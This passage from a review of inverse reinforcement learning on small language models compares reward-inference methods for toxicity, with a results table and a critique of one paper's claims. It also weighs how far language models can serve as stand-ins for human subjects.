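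Joselowitz and colleagues also looked for different rewards that fit equally well. They saved the smaller model's inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and eight of these versions had an F1 score above 0.80. (F1 combines the share of flagged comments that belong in a class with the share of the class that the method flags.) Some of the eight gave large penalties to toxic comments, and others gave large bonuses to non-toxic ones. The researchers suggest that these versions reflect different human preferences, but all eight were inferred from a model trained once on a single reward. Many of the differences may be harmless, since subtracting a constant from every score turns a bonus for non-toxic text into a penalty for toxic text without changing which reply scores higher. Testing whether the differences matter would require training a model on each version and comparing the results.

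### Learning from the difficult pairs

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this ambiguity by focusing on "failures", pairs of replies that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method adds a correction to the reward, trained only on these pairs, and requires a larger gap between the two replies' scores. It identifies failures from toxicity labels or, without labels, from a small or negative gap.

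They trained four models with 135 to 410 million parameters to avoid toxic replies, using a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each model family, they generated 20,000 pairs of replies to the same prompts, one from before training and one from after, and labelled the later one as preferred. The baselines were standard maximum-margin and maximum-entropy methods. The table shows the results for Pythia-410M. AUC is the chance that the reward scores a randomly chosen preferred reply above a randomly chosen rejected one, and lower STARC distances are better.

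| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures from gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

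The version without labels made the best predictions, but Patel and colleagues' table shows that its STARC distances from the true reward were larger than either baseline's. This contradicts their statement that it came closest. If the scores followed normal distributions, its best distance of 0.822 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.66 with the true reward, compared with 0.76 for the maximum-margin baseline and 0.80 for the best version with labels. In Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, too, the method that predicted best was not the one that recovered the reward best.

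The paper also offers a proof that adding the stricter requirements shrinks the set of possible rewards. Patel and colleagues conclude that the distance to the true reward cannot increase, but this doesn't follow, because the smaller set may leave out the true reward. Suppose the trained model writes a more toxic reply to one prompt than the original did. The true reward disagrees with the label, so the method treats the pair as a failure and puts more emphasis on fitting the wrong answer. Such pairs could explain the larger distances in the version without labels, though the experiments did not test this.

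Even so, the inferred rewards were useful for training. In one of the other models, toxic replies fell to about 6% with a reward from the new method, 9% with one from a standard method and 4% with the true reward. The new method also classified 82% of 10,000 Jigsaw comments correctly, compared with 77% for the standard method. These results add to those of Joselowitz and colleagues but aren't fully independent of them, since the two papers share several authors and both study toxicity.

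### How far a language model can stand in for a person

A language model gives an experimenter things that no human participant can. The experimenter chooses the reward, can ask the same question thousands of times, and can train copies of the model on different rewards to see whether a method tells them apart. The experimenter can also calculate the exact probability of any reply. PPO usually includes a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the original model π₀. If training reached the best possible policy π under this penalty, the reward difference between two replies to the same prompt would be

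$$R(o)-R(o') = \lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_0(o)} - \ln\frac{\pi(o')}{\pi_0(o')}\right]$$

For example, if training doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of another, the first reply's reward would be 1.39λ higher than the second's. This is the Boltzmann formula weighted by the original model's probabilities, and it identifies the reward up to a constant for each prompt. In practice, training stops before reaching the best policy, so comparing this estimate with the known reward would show how much incomplete training distorts the estimate. Joselowitz and Patel and their colleagues used samples of text instead of these probabilities.

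The resemblance to people is limited, however. Patel and colleagues treat each reply as a single choice, which leaves out the planning errors, changing temptations and false beliefs that make human behaviour hard to interpret. The models are also tiny by current standards, and their reward measures only one easily recognised quality. Patel and colleagues propose moving to models with more than 70 billion parameters and to goals such as factual accuracy.

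A participant in the delivery game may not care about the prices that the experimenter taught, and a language model may likewise not act on the reward that its developers used to train it. After PPO, the larger Pythia model still wrote toxic replies almost as often as before, so most of its behaviour reflected its earlier training. A method that accurately inferred what drove that behaviour would have failed the test, because it would not have returned the toxicity reward.
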